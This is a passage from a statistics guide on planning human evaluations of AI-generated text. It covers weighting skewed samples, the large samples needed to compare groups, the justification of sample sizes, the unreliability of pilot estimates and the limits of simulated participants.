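They then trained models on the balanced, unbalanced and repaired labels. As the two types of annotator differed more, the models trained on unbalanced labels became worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. The models trained on repaired labels did about as well as those trained on balanced labels. The models' F1 scores, which depend only on yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed. This makes sense because a bias of a few points changes the estimated share for almost every tweet but reverses the majority only when opinion is closely divided. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the repair clearly helped only on tweets that divided the annotators.

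The simulation was a favourable test, since the researchers knew every annotator's type and type was the only thing that skewed the sample. The copied labels add no new information. After the repair, each tweet has 12 labels, but they come from nine people and have an effective sample size of eight.

### What weighting can't repair

Weighting can't represent a group that is missing from the sample. If nobody over 35 takes part, their share of the sample is zero, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Having only a few people from the group is little better. In the chatbot study *MAESTRO*, all but three of the 33 participants were under 35. Weighting this sample to the population in the example would give each of the three older people 23 times the weight of a younger one and reduce the effective sample size to 6. The three were also students, so they would poorly represent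 older people in general.

A team also can't weight by a trait it didn't record. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a public log of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. For each vote, the log includes a code derived from the voter's network address, the time, the language of the prompt and details of the conversation, but not the voter's age, gender or education. Outside researchers could therefore weight the votes by language, but not by those three traits.

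Weighting a sample by some traits may barely reduce its skew in others. The Facebook survey weighted by traits including age, gender and state, but not by education. In March 2021, people with no education beyond high school made up 39% of US adults but only 19% of the survey's sample, and weighting raised this to just 21%. People with postgraduate degrees made up 11% of adults but 18% of the weighted sample. According to the Census Bureau survey, 67% of people with postgraduate degrees had received a vaccine, compared with 39% of those with no education beyond high school.

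Applying the bias rule to these education figures gives an overestimate of about 3 points. The survey's state estimates that month were 16 points too high on average, so education explains only a small part of the error. The Census Bureau survey did weight by education and ethnicity but was still 14 points too high by May. The people who answered must have differed from others of the same age, education and ethnicity, perhaps because vaccinated people were more willing to answer.

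Weighting relies on the participants in each group being typical of that group. When they aren't, it can increase the bias. Suppose that 80% of the older people who volunteer for AI studies prefer B, compared with 50% of older people in general. The unweighted result would then average 72.5% and the weighted result 77%. The weighted result is further from the true 56% because weighting gives more influence to the least typical participants. Enthusiasm for AI could plausibly have this effect, and a study that records only age and gender can't correct for it.

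### When skew does little harm

Even a very skewed sample causes no bias if the groups respond alike, and it causes little if their responses differ only slightly. If 53% of younger people and 47% of older people prefer B, the same excess of younger participants moves the result by 2.7 points. That could reverse a close result, but with 24 participants it would be indistinguishable from random variation.

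A skewed sample can also match the target population. If a company is building a writing tool for its own students or employees, they are the right people to ask. A general chatbot's users may differ from the adult population. OpenAI (2026) reported that in the first quarter of the year, people under 35 still sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages, although the share from older users was growing. More than half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer had typically feminine names. A young sample may therefore suit a study of ChatGPT users fairly well, but a mostly male one wouldn't. The match also depends on whether the study is about users or messages, since heavy users send more of the messages.

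A skewed sample that biases absolute scores often leaves the comparison between two systems unchanged. If younger people rate every summary half a point higher than older people do, over-representing them by 45 percentage points raises the average ratings of systems A and B by about 0.23 points each, so the difference between them stays the same. The skew biases the comparison only if the age groups differ in how much they prefer one system to the other.

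Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when people became harder to please over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for pairs of models that had not changed. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, so the higher standards did not favour either model.

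The Facebook survey's designers defended it with a version of this argument in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They had built the survey to track trends and compare places, which a biased sample can do if the bias stays roughly constant. By early May 2021, its ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the official one, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on a date in March when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. For estimating the national rate, by contrast, the survey was worth a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

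But Bradley and colleagues showed that the error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The same could happen to a team that tests every new version of a chatbot on its own students. The students' reactions can show whether the versions are improving only if the intended users react to the changes in the same way. A new version with more slang and jokes might please the students and irritate other users.

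### Equal numbers of men and women

Papers sometimes cite an even gender split as evidence of a balanced sample. An even split removes the bias from gender if the target population is also evenly split, but it doesn't remove bias from other traits. If 9 of the 18 younger participants and 3 of the 6 older ones are women, the sample is balanced by gender, but the bias from age is still 9 points.

The sample in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI help, was balanced by gender but not by education. Its 398 participants, from Canada, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, included 204 women and 184 men, and 97.5% of them had an undergraduate degree. If people without degrees respond differently to AI help, the even gender split does not correct the resulting bias, and weighting could do little because the sample included only about ten such people.

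Matching a sample on several traits one at a time can still leave out whole groups. A sample of 12 younger women and 12 older men is balanced by gender and by age group, but it includes no older women or younger men. If older women dislike a system that everyone else enjoys, the results won't show it.

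## Can a small study compare groups of people?

A study with a few dozen participants can detect a difference between groups only if it is enormous. Suppose that 15 men and 15 women each choose between systems A and B, and that 11 of the men (73%) and 8 of the women (53%) prefer B. The gap is 20 percentage points, but it comes from just three votes. Its standard error is

√(0.73 × 0.27/15 + 0.53 × 0.47/15) = 0.172

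The 95% confidence interval runs from −14 to 54, which is 1.96 × 17.2, or about 34 points, to each side. (Wilson's formula gives −13 to 48.) The result makes it unlikely that women's support for B is more than 14 points above men's, or that men's is more than 54 points above women's. It is consistent with any gap in between, including none. If men and women had identical preferences, a gap of three or more votes in either direction would occur about a third of the time.

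Unequal groups make the comparison even less precise. With 18 younger and 6 older participants, the interval around the estimated difference between the two groups would extend about 46 points in each direction.

### Why comparing groups takes more people

Statisticians call such a gap an interaction, because the preference between systems depends on the participant's group. Gelman (2018) argued in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that detecting an interaction typically takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, here the overall preference for B. The 16 comes from multiplying two factors of four.

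Comparing groups takes more people partly because the gap between two groups is noisier than the overall result. Each group contains half of the participants, so its standard error is about √2 times that of the whole sample. Subtracting one group's result from the other's combines the noise of both and multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it about twice that of the overall result. In the example, the standard error of the gap is 17.2 points, compared with 8.8 points for B's overall share of 63%. Halving it would take four times as many people.

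The other factor of four comes from Gelman's assumption that the gap between groups is half as large as the main effect, because detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many people. For example, if 60% of people prefer B, the main effect is 10 points above an even split, so the gap would be 5 points, with 62.5% of men and 57.5% of women preferring B.

A study with 80% power for this main result needs about 196 people, half of them men. The true margin of 10 points is then 2.8 standard errors. The true gap between men and women is 5 points and its standard error is twice as large, so the gap is only 0.7 standard errors. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the estimated gap would do so about 10% of the time. A study with 80% power for the gap would need about 3,100 people. In the study with 196, the significant gaps would average about 17 points,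 more than three times the true gap.

A small study can even get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. With 15 men and 15 women and the same 5-point gap, women would appear to like B more than men do in about a third of studies. *When Do Interaction/Moderation Effects Stabilize in Linear Regression?* found a similar problem in simulations, where between 11% and 45% of estimated interactions had the wrong sign with 100 people or fewer. In a realistic psychology study, the estimates stabilised only at 3,800 people. Those simulations used continuous variables, often measured with error, so comparisons between accurately recorded groups may need fewer people.

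### What if the gap isn't half the main effect?

The number 16 depends on the assumed size of the gap, as Gelman acknowledges in a 2023 explanation of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. For two equal groups whose votes aren't too lopsided, the total number of people needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (2.8 / gap)²

where the gap is a fraction, such as 0.05 for 5 points. The table applies this to three populations in which 60% of people prefer B overall.

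| Men who prefer B | Women who prefer B | Gap | People needed to detect the gap | Multiple of the 196 needed for the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 57.5% | 5 points | about 3,100 | 16 |
| 65% | 55% | 10 points | about 780 | 4 |
| 70% | 50% | 20 points | about 200 | 1 |

In 2014, Uri Simonsohn proposed a different rule, which the textbook chapter *The ‘No-Way’ Interactions* reproduces with simulations. If an effect exists in one group but not in another, showing the difference takes four times as many people as showing the effect in the first group alone. In the last row of the table, a study of men only would need about 49 participants to detect the men's 70% preference, while comparing men with women would take 196. This agrees with Gelman's arithmetic. The margin averaged over both groups is half the margin among men, so detecting the main result also takes 196 people.

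To use Simonsohn's rule, researchers must assume how much the effect shrinks, but they don't have to guess how large interactions usually are. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of vanishing, the sample size multiple rises from four to about eight. A complete reversal is much easier to detect. With the same number of people, power in one of the chapter's simulations was 58% when the effect vanished in one group and 99% when it reversed.

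Some statisticians reject the general claim that interactions are hard to detect. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, simulated experiments with 40 people in which main effects and interactions had the same regression coefficient, and found about 35% power for both. If a regression codes men as +1 and women as −1, the coefficient for gender is half the gap between them, so a coefficient equal to the 10-point margin means a gap of 20 points. Gelman's formula also gives equal power for a gap of that size, as the last row of the table shows.

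The dispute is therefore about which gaps are realistic. *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) shows that changing the coding changes what "the same size" means but not the test. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* adds that in an experiment with two treatments, all the coefficients are equal only if neither treatment works without the other, a condition it describes as unlikely in practice.

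*In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) warns against assuming that every interaction is small. It cites estimates from psychology that detecting a typical interaction takes 256 people if the effect reverses between groups, 1,024 if it vanishes in one group, and 5,575 if it only shrinks. It also cites a review of replication attempts in psychology and economics, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other results. This difference could be due to low power or to researchers searching through subgroups until they found something.

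For AI text, the multiple of 16 could easily be too high or too low. If two systems are almost tied overall, the gap between groups may be larger than the overall margin, which would make 16 too high. If one system wins by 80 to 20, a gap of a few points is far less than half the margin, so 16 is too low. The size of the gap itself is a better guide to how many people a study needs. If 53% of younger people and 47% of older people prefer B, the two groups favor different systems, but detecting the 6-point gap still takes about 2,200 people.

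A within-subjects design improves the precision of the main result and the group comparison equally, so the group comparison is still harder to make.

### Three ways to misread group results

Showing that two groups differ requires comparing them directly. Researchers often test each group separately instead, and conclude that the groups differ because only one result is significant. Suppose one more man had chosen B, making it 12 of 15 men and 8 of 15 women. The men's preference would be significant (p of about 0.035) and the women's would not (p of 1), but the difference between men and women would not be significant either (p of about 0.25).

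Very different p-values can come from similar results. As Gelman (2019) points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, results with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two groups of the same size, the difference between them has a larger standard error, and is only about 1.1 times that error.

It is a mistake to conclude that two groups differ because a result is significant in only one of them. Rich-Edwards and Maney (2023), in *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility*, consider a study with 80% power for its main result and no true difference between men and women. Each half of the sample has only about 50% power, so the result will be significant in exactly one of the two groups about half the time.

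Nobody seems to have counted how often studies of AI text claim a difference between groups without a valid comparison, but the mistake is common elsewhere. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. Only 24% supported the claim with a valid comparison. In 55.5%, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated differing results as evidence of a difference between the sexes. In 9%, the paper's own comparison contradicted its title. Half the papers studied only animals, but the share with valid support was still only 34% among those with only human participants. Most of the unsupported claims could still be true, because the papers didn't properly test them.

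A study that finds no significant difference between groups has not shown that they agree. The original result of 11 men and 8 women is not significant, but the confidence interval includes gaps of more than 50 percentage points. To claim agreement, the team would need an equivalence test. Even if men and women had identical preferences, that test would need about 860 people to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points.

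Testing each group separately can also hide a real difference. If 11 of 15 men but 4 of 15 women prefer B, neither group's preference is significant and the overall vote is tied, yet the difference between the groups is significant (p of about 0.03). Rich-Edwards and Maney describe a case from a study of children, in which abdominal obesity was not significantly associated with a measure of blood fats in either girls or boys. The associations ran in opposite directions, and comparing them directly gave a p-value of 0.001.

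Testing many comparisons can also produce false findings. If a team compares groups by ten unrelated traits and none of them matters, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reporting only the significant trait makes a chance result look like a discovery. Singling out a striking text can mislead in the same way. The gap between Black and white raters of the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES would be significant if it were the only conversation tested, but Homan and colleagues picked it from 350.

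When researchers test many traits, low power makes the significant results less likely to be true. Suppose that one in ten of the traits tested has a real effect, and that power is 10%. Out of 1,000 tests, 100 involve a real effect and 10 of those reach significance, while the other 900 produce 45 false positives at the 5% significance level. Only 18% of the significant results are true. With 80% power, the share would be 64%. Schweizer and Köppel recommend considering this share, the positive predictive value, when planning a study. One example they give of a test that is unlikely to find a real effect is testing for a gender difference without any theory or earlier evidence.

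### What a small study can still do

A small study can publish its results by group without testing each group for significance. Counts such as "11 of 15 men and 8 of 15 women preferred B" are useful, provided the groups are large enough to protect privacy. Rich-Edwards and Maney advise exploratory studies to report the main result for all participants together and, where possible, to share the raw data with each participant's group marked. They also recommend calculating the interaction regardless of statistical power and reporting its size with a confidence interval. Seven studies with 30 people each would together have about enough participants to detect a 20-point gap, but only if all seven published their group results, including those that showed no notable difference.

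If one group matters most, the team can recruit only that group. A sample of 30 women gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for women's preferences, compared with about 13 for a sample of 15. Recruiting one group makes sense for a tool meant for older people or for nurses, and it removes the temptation to compare groups. However, the study then can't show whether anyone else would respond differently. Recruiting two contrasting groups is worthwhile at this size only if the team has good reason to expect a gap of around 50 points. Doctors and patients might differ that much when judging medical answers that contain subtle errors.

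A third option is *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small. In a simple version, the share of the observed gap that remains is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is how much groups typically differ from the average and s is the standard error of one group's result. In the example, s is about 12.4 points. If earlier research suggests that τ is about 5 points, the share is 14%, and the estimated gap between men and women shrinks from 20 points to about 3. Its 95% credible interval runs from about −10 to 16, much narrower than the original one.

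The extra precision comes from the assumption about τ. Two groups of 15 provide almost no information about how much groups differ in general, so the team has to take τ from other sources. If τ were 15 points instead of 5, the estimated gap would be about 12 points. Reporting the result for several values of τ lets readers see how much the estimate depends on this choice.

The assumption matters much less with large groups. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of HUMAINE's 22 demographic groups. If two groups of 1,848 people judged the same two systems, the interval for the gap between the groups would be only about ±3 points, and partial pooling with a τ of 5 points would keep 95% of the observed gap.

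But HUMAINE compared 28 chatbots, which form 378 possible pairs, so the smallest group averaged only about five comparisons per pair. Petrova and colleagues therefore also used partial pooling. Their model starts by assuming that groups differ little and estimates τ from the data, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. It analyses all the comparisons together, so a chatbot's matches against all 27 others help to estimate how much each group likes it.

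## How should the number and mix of participants be decided?

A team should first decide what it wants to conclude and the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether it can afford enough participants. The right mix depends on whom the conclusion is about. Money and access often determine the number first, which is legitimate if the team says so and works out what a study of that size can show.

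### What each reason for a sample size justifies

Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* lists six grounds for a sample size: measuring the whole population, statistical power, precision, limited resources, rules of thumb, and no reason at all. Caine adds saturation, which applies to interviews and other qualitative work. Whichever ground a team gives, Lakens holds that the value of the data depends on whether the sample is large enough for the team's goal.

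A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a chosen size. Nobody knows the true difference beforehand, so Lakens recommends planning for the smallest one that would matter. Suppose a company would replace system A with system B only if readers rated B's summaries at least half a point higher. If the true difference is 0.2 points, a study planned for half a point will probably miss it, but the company wouldn't have switched anyway. A team that also wants to report equivalence needs enough participants for an equivalence test too. In one of Lakens's examples, with two groups and 90% power, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations requires 133 people per group, and ruling out a difference that large requires 136.

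The usual target of 80% power is a convention, and *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*, which covers psychology, notes that researchers often don't justify it. Combined with the usual 5% significance level, it means a one in five chance of missing a real difference but only a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. A company choosing between two equally expensive systems has no obvious reason to treat a false alarm as so much worse than a miss.

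Planning for precision suits a team that wants to know how large a difference is. The approximate number of people is

n = (1.96 × s / margin)²

where s is the standard deviation of people's differences and the margin is how far the 95% confidence interval should extend to each side. If s is 1.2 points, a margin of half a point takes 23 people and a margin of a quarter of a point takes 89. Lakens points out that no literature says how narrow an interval should be. A team usually wants a certain width because it needs to tell one size of difference from another, and in that case it is really planning a test.

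Saturation is the point in a series of interviews at which participants stop raising anything new. Reaching it supports a claim that the list of problems or opinions is nearly complete, but doesn't show how common each one is. The list can still miss less common problems. Twelve interviews have a 93% chance of including someone with a problem that affects one user in five, but only a 46% chance for a problem that affects one in twenty. Caine adds that researchers can't predict when they will reach saturation and find it hard to prove that they have.

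If the target population is small, the team may be able to ask everyone. A company with 40 support staff could have all of them compare the two systems. The choice of people would then add no sampling error, though the texts would still be a sample. If the company instead chose 24 of the 40 at random, the standard error of the share of votes for a system would be about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 10 for 24 people from a very large population.

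Limited resources explain why a study is small, but they don't show that it is worth running. Lakens suggests asking whether someone will have to make a decision even if no data are collected. If so, even a small study helps. When 65% of the population prefers system B to system A, a vote among 25 people has a 31% chance of reaching significance but a 94% chance of giving B the majority. For a team that has to choose one of the systems soon, the second figure is the relevant one.

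Custom is the weakest reason for choosing a sample size. Lakens recalls that psychologists in 2005 commonly tested 15 people per condition and that nobody could say why. Later advice was to use more than 50 unless the effect is large, but careless citation has turned this into a reason to stop at 50. Caine found that 12 was the most common sample size at CHI. A within-subjects study with 12 people has 80% power only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A team may learn from custom what reviewers will accept, but a sample size copied from an earlier study is only as good as the reasons for choosing it.

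### Is any study too small?

In *Current sample size conventions*, a paper about medical research, Bacchetti (2010) argues that no cutoff separates adequate sample sizes from inadequate ones. Caine took the phrase "threshold myth" from this paper. According to Bacchetti, each added participant adds less than the one before, so halving the sample always keeps more than half of a study's expected value.

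The voting example fits this description. When 65% prefer B, a study with 50 people has about three fifths of the power of one with 100. The chance that the majority picks the right system falls even more slowly, from 94% with 25 people to 83% with nine, and neither figure drops suddenly when power falls below 80%.

Bacchetti also objects that power calculations depend on guesses. Doubling the assumed standard deviation quadruples the calculated sample size. Bacchetti cites a check of trials in four leading medical journals, which found that wrong guesses about the standard deviation put the sample size off by more than a factor of two in over half the trials and by more than a factor of five in about a quarter. Researchers who already know how many participants they can afford can adjust the guesses until the formula produces that number. Bacchetti would rather they justified the sample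 size by its cost.

One of the cost-based rules in the paper chooses the sample size that minimises the total cost divided by the square root of the number of participants. If a study has a fixed set-up cost and a constant cost per person, that sample size is the set-up cost divided by the cost per person. A study that costs $720 to set up and $30 per participant would have 24 participants. Bacchetti recommends this rule mainly for new questions about which researchers know very little, and argues that no larger sample gives better value for money in such cases.

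The case against small studies is that selective publication can make the published record misleading, even though each study adds a little information, as Bacchetti says. Suppose 100 teams each ask 25 people to choose between A and B, and 55% of the population prefers B. If all the teams publish, readers have 2,500 votes and can estimate B's share to within about one percentage point. If only the teams with significant results publish, readers see about seven studies, in which B's share averages about 70%.

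Ortloff and colleagues found some sign of this in CHI papers. Those with larger samples reported smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.29 for between-subjects designs and −0.24 for within-subjects designs. Both are weaker than the −0.48 that an earlier analysis found in psychology. As in the cyber security studies, selective publication is only one possible explanation. Another is that some papers give effect sizes only for their significant results.

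Requiring larger samples would only partly solve the problem. If the 100 teams had each asked 100 people, the significant results in B's favour would still average about 63%, when the true figure is 55%. The exaggeration would disappear only if the teams published every result. On this point, the calculation supports the title of Bacchetti's later letter, *Small sample size is not the real problem* (2013).

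The two positions therefore lead to different advice for research teams and reviewers. A team that commits in advance to publishing its result needn't apologise for having 24 participants. A reviewer shouldn't reject the study for its size alone, but can fairly ask what it could detect and whether the team would have submitted a null result. Caine, who accepts Bacchetti's criticism of thresholds, still wants reviewers to insist on a power analysis when a study uses statistical tests.

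### Why a small pilot is a poor guide to the difference

A power analysis needs an assumed difference, and many teams would take it from a *pilot*, a small trial run before the main study. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, call such estimates "essentially useless" for this purpose because they are so noisy. In their example, 94 of 100 treated patients and 90 of 100 untreated patients survive in a pilot. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from 4 points of harm to 12 points of benefit. If the true benefit is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many people as it would for a benefit of 4 points.

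Pilots for AI text are usually much smaller than 200 people. Suppose 12 people rate both systems' summaries, the true difference is 0.3 points and the standard deviation of people's differences is 1.2. The pilot's standard error is 0.35 points, so an estimate of 0.65 would not be unusual. A main study planned to detect 0.65 points with 80% power would have 27 people, but detecting the true difference with the same power takes about 126. With 27 people, the study has about a one in four chance of detecting the true difference.

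Pilots that happen to give low estimates don't balance this out, because teams that get one tend to drop the planned study. A pilot estimate of 0.1 points would require more than 1,100 people, and few teams would go ahead. As Lakens explains, the studies that do go ahead come disproportionately from pilots that overestimated the effect.

Published results cause the same problem. Lakens describes a significant result from a study with three conditions and 15 people in each. Taken at face value, it implies that a follow-up needs 17 people per condition, while a correction that assumes only significant results get published raises this to 73. A simpler precaution is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the earlier estimate. For the pilot that found 0.65 points, the lower end is about 0.35, which leads to a main study of about 94 people. This is safer, but it is still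 a guess based on a noisy estimate.

This conflicts with Lee's advice to estimate the preference margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and then calculate how many votes the main study needs. If the population splits 60 to 40, the study needs 263 votes for 90% power. With a 30-vote pilot, the calculation gives 73 votes if the pilot's estimate is one standard error too high, and more than 23,000 if it is one standard error too low. With a 100-vote pilot, it gives about 120 and 1,000. Lee's pilot can distinguish a large margin from a small one, which may be enough to decide whether a main study is affordable, but its estimate is too imprecise for calculating the sample size, particularly when the margin is small and precision matters most.

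Pilots are much better at exposing practical problems, such as unclear instructions or a task that takes too long. CHI researchers seem to use them mainly in this way. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot study. The pilots most often changed the main study's design (29%), tasks (25%) or technical set-up (18%). Only 22% of the papers gave detailed findings from the pilot, and 6% gave no findings. These percentages are rough, because a person who checked the model's labels for how papers were organised found only 53% to 73% of them correct, depending on the category.

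When a team can't predict how large a difference to expect, a *sequential design* often makes better use of the same participants. The team plans in advance to analyse the data once partway through and stop early if the result is already clear. Analysing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive, so each analysis needs a stricter significance threshold. With analyses after 12 and 24 people, requiring a p-value below about 0.029 each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, while using 0.05 both times would raise it to about 8%. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the difference, so this design is better for making decisions than for producing precise estimates.

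### Finding a realistic difference without a pilot

Gelman and colleagues propose working up from individuals. The researcher first guesses the effect on someone for whom the treatment works as intended, X. Effects on other people who respond at all might range from zero to X, with an average of about half of X, and some people won't respond. The average effect is then roughly

(1 − share unaffected) × 0.5 × X

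By default, they assume that half of the people are unaffected, so the average is a quarter of X. For marketing, which most people ignore, they assume that 90% are unaffected, so the average is a twentieth of X.

Suppose system B adds a sentence of background to each summary, and its designers believe this is worth a full point to a reader who needs it. If half of readers already know the background, the formula predicts an average gain of only 0.25 points. Both defaults are rules of thumb, and Gelman and colleagues tried versions of the procedure on just three researchers, one of whom got an average that seemed implausible. The procedure is mainly useful for making a team consider who would not notice the improvement at all.

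Another option is to look at the effect sizes found in similar studies. Ortloff and colleagues extracted 6,712 effect sizes from 599 CHI papers with help from a language model. They took each paper's median effect, divided the papers into thirds from smallest to largest, and used the middle of each third as a typical small, medium or large effect. For between-subjects studies, these typical effects were 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09 standard deviations.

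A study needs just over 80 people per group to detect the medium effect with 80% power, and about 325 per group to detect the small one. The median between-subjects sample in the same collection was 50 people in total. With two equal groups and the same power, a study of that size can detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, almost twice the medium effect.

Even these benchmarks are probably too high. They draw only on papers that reported effect sizes, and Ortloff and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated them and recommend allowing a buffer. Gelman and colleagues would distrust them for the same reason. The benchmarks also vary a lot by field. A large between-subjects effect corresponded to a correlation of 0.40 in security and privacy research but 0.61 across CHI as a whole, and AI text is not one of the 12 fields. The benchmarks are most useful for spotting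 study plans that are too optimistic. If a study needs an effect of a full standard deviation to succeed, the team is counting on an effect that would be large even among published results.

The size of a difference in standard deviations also depends on how many texts each participant rates. In the summary example, half a point is about 0.4 standard deviations if each participant rates one text, but 0.8 if each participant's score is an average over ten different texts, because averaging removes much of the noise. A benchmark from a study with one design can therefore badly mislead a team that uses another. Teams can avoid this by stating the smallest important difference in points on the rating scale.

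### A plan for 24 people

Suppose the team can afford 24 participants and B must beat A by 0.5 points on a five-point scale to be worth its extra cost. The variances are those of the earlier crossed design: 0.25 for people's leanings, 0.25 for texts' leanings and 1.0 for everything else. The table gives the smallest difference each plan would detect with 80% power, calculated as 2.8 standard errors. The last column uses a variance between people of 0.5, in case the team's guess of 0.25 is too low.

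| Texts | Read by each person | Smallest difference detected | If people vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 for everyone | 10 | 0.56 points | 0.63 points |
| The same 20 for everyone | 20 | 0.44 points | 0.53 points |
| The same 30 for everyone | 30 | 0.40 points | 0.49 points |
| A different 10 for each person | 10 | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |

Ten shared texts aren't quite enough. Twenty would be enough without recruiting anyone else, whereas keeping ten would require about 51 people. (Allowing for having to estimate the variances from so few people and texts raises the first two figures to about 0.60 and 0.46, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Giving each person a different ten texts is better still, because it takes half as much reading as 20 shared texts and leaves room for error in the assumptions. It requires summaries of 240 articles, which the two systems can produce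 cheaply.

The team should also decide in advance how it will interpret the result. With different texts for each person, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.26 points to each side. An observed difference below 0.24 would rule out an advantage of half a point, and one above 0.76 would show that the advantage is larger than that. Results in between would leave open whether the advantage reaches half a point, even though most of them would be significant and the study would have enough power to detect a half-point difference.

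### One group sampled well or many sampled thinly

The same 24 participants could all come from one group or be drawn from the whole population. In the earlier voting example, 70% of people under 35 and 50% of older people prefer B, and under-35s make up 30% of the population, so B's overall share is 56%. A random sample of 24 under-35s would estimate that group's preference for B with a standard error of 9 percentage points, while a random sample of 24 people from the whole population would estimate B's overall share with a standard error of 10 points.

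Narrowing the population barely improves precision, but it changes which people the result describes. The young sample's result would be 14 points too high on average if applied to everyone. The broad sample would include only about seven under-35s, so its standard error for that group alone would be about 17 points.

This comparison assumes random sampling, which is far easier in a narrow population. A hospital testing a summarising tool can draw 24 names at random from its list of nurses and follow up with those who don't reply. Nobody has a list of "people who read news in English", and an open invitation mostly attracts people who like taking part in studies. When a broad sample would consist of whoever volunteered, a team may learn more by choosing a narrower population it can sample properly and limiting its conclusion to that group.

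For a broad population, *quotas* are the most practical safeguard. The team sets the number of places for each group in advance and stops accepting people from a group once its places are full. In the example, it would reserve 7 places for under-35s and 17 for older people. Setting the mix before recruitment preserves much more precision than correcting it afterwards by weighting. With quotas, all 24 people count equally, whereas a weighted sample of 18 younger and 6 older people is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 11 or 12.

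Like weighting, quotas can't correct for who volunteers within each group. *Stratified sampling* deals with this by drawing people at random from each group, or stratum, but it requires a list of the population and a good response rate. Online panels that recruit "by strata" often fall between the two methods, because they invite members of each group, but those members originally chose to join the panel.

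A team with 24 participants can balance only one or two traits, because two age groups, two genders and two levels of education make eight combinations with three people each. The team should therefore choose the traits most likely to affect the judgments it is studying. These could be expertise for factual answers or experience with AI for a writing tool. Gender is the easiest trait to balance, but it made little difference on average in the large datasets.

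When a smaller group matters in its own right, the team could consider recruiting equal numbers from each group. With 12 younger and 12 older people, it would learn more about the younger group than with only seven younger people. To estimate the overall share, it would then have to weight the results back to 30% younger and 70% older, which reduces the effective sample size from 24 to about 21.

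If a team can fund a second study, repeating the first in a contrasting group is often more informative than adding more of the same people. Suppose 24 students prefer B by 0.6 points, and 24 retired people reading new articles prefer it by 0.5. If each person reads different texts, both confidence intervals exclude zero, so B's lead is unlikely to be limited to students or to the first set of articles. But the two studies together would reliably detect only a gap of about half a point or more between the groups, so they can't show that students and retired people like B equally. The team should commit to the second study before seeing the first result. If it repeats a study only when the first result is favorable, it will start from an exaggerated estimate and may mistake the lower second result for a difference between the groups.

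### Can simulated participants fill the gap?

A language model can simulate a participant. The team describes a person to it, such as a retired teacher who reads the news every morning, and asks which summary that person would prefer. A thousand such answers cost very little, which makes the method appealing for increasing statistical power and representing people who are hard to recruit.

Counting the simulated answers as participants would be a serious mistake because they all come from the same model. If the model is biased toward long summaries, every simulated participant may share that bias, and adding more won't average it out. By the earlier formula for repeated judgments, if the errors of any two simulated participants have a correlation of 0.5, even a million of them provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

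Simulated people may also disagree with each other too little. If differences between real people have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and differences between simulated people only 0.4, a power analysis based on the simulation will give a ninth of the sample size the study needs. Checking the simulation's average rating against the human average is not enough to validate it, because the averages can match even when the simulated ratings vary too little.

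A sounder method uses the model to adjust a human result. The model predicts the judgments of the 24 real participants from their descriptions, and then those of thousands of other people described to match the target population. If its predictions are more favourable to B for the 24 than for the thousands, the sample probably happened to include too many people who like B, and the team lowers its estimate accordingly. A general bias towards B raises both sets of predictions equally and cancels out. At best, with unlimited simulated people, n real participants become worth

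n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's predictions and the real participants' judgments. With r at 0.3, the 24 people are worth 26. With 0.5 they are worth 32, and with 0.7 they are worth 47.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts differences between people, and knowing that B is better on average adds nothing. If age were the model's only useful clue, and explained 0.7% of the variation as in an earlier example, the 24 people would give the precision of 24.2. The PRISM-X results are also discouraging, because chatbots given a description of a participant's demographic traits did no better at pleasing that person than a generic model did. A fuller profile that includes the person's past choices may predict more, but collecting it takes much of the effort that simulation was supposed to save.

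A small study also can't establish how well the predictions work. If the correlation among 24 people is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.75, so the sample might be as informative as one of anywhere from 24 to 55 people. Evidence from a larger study would help if that study involved the same kind of judgment and similar participants.

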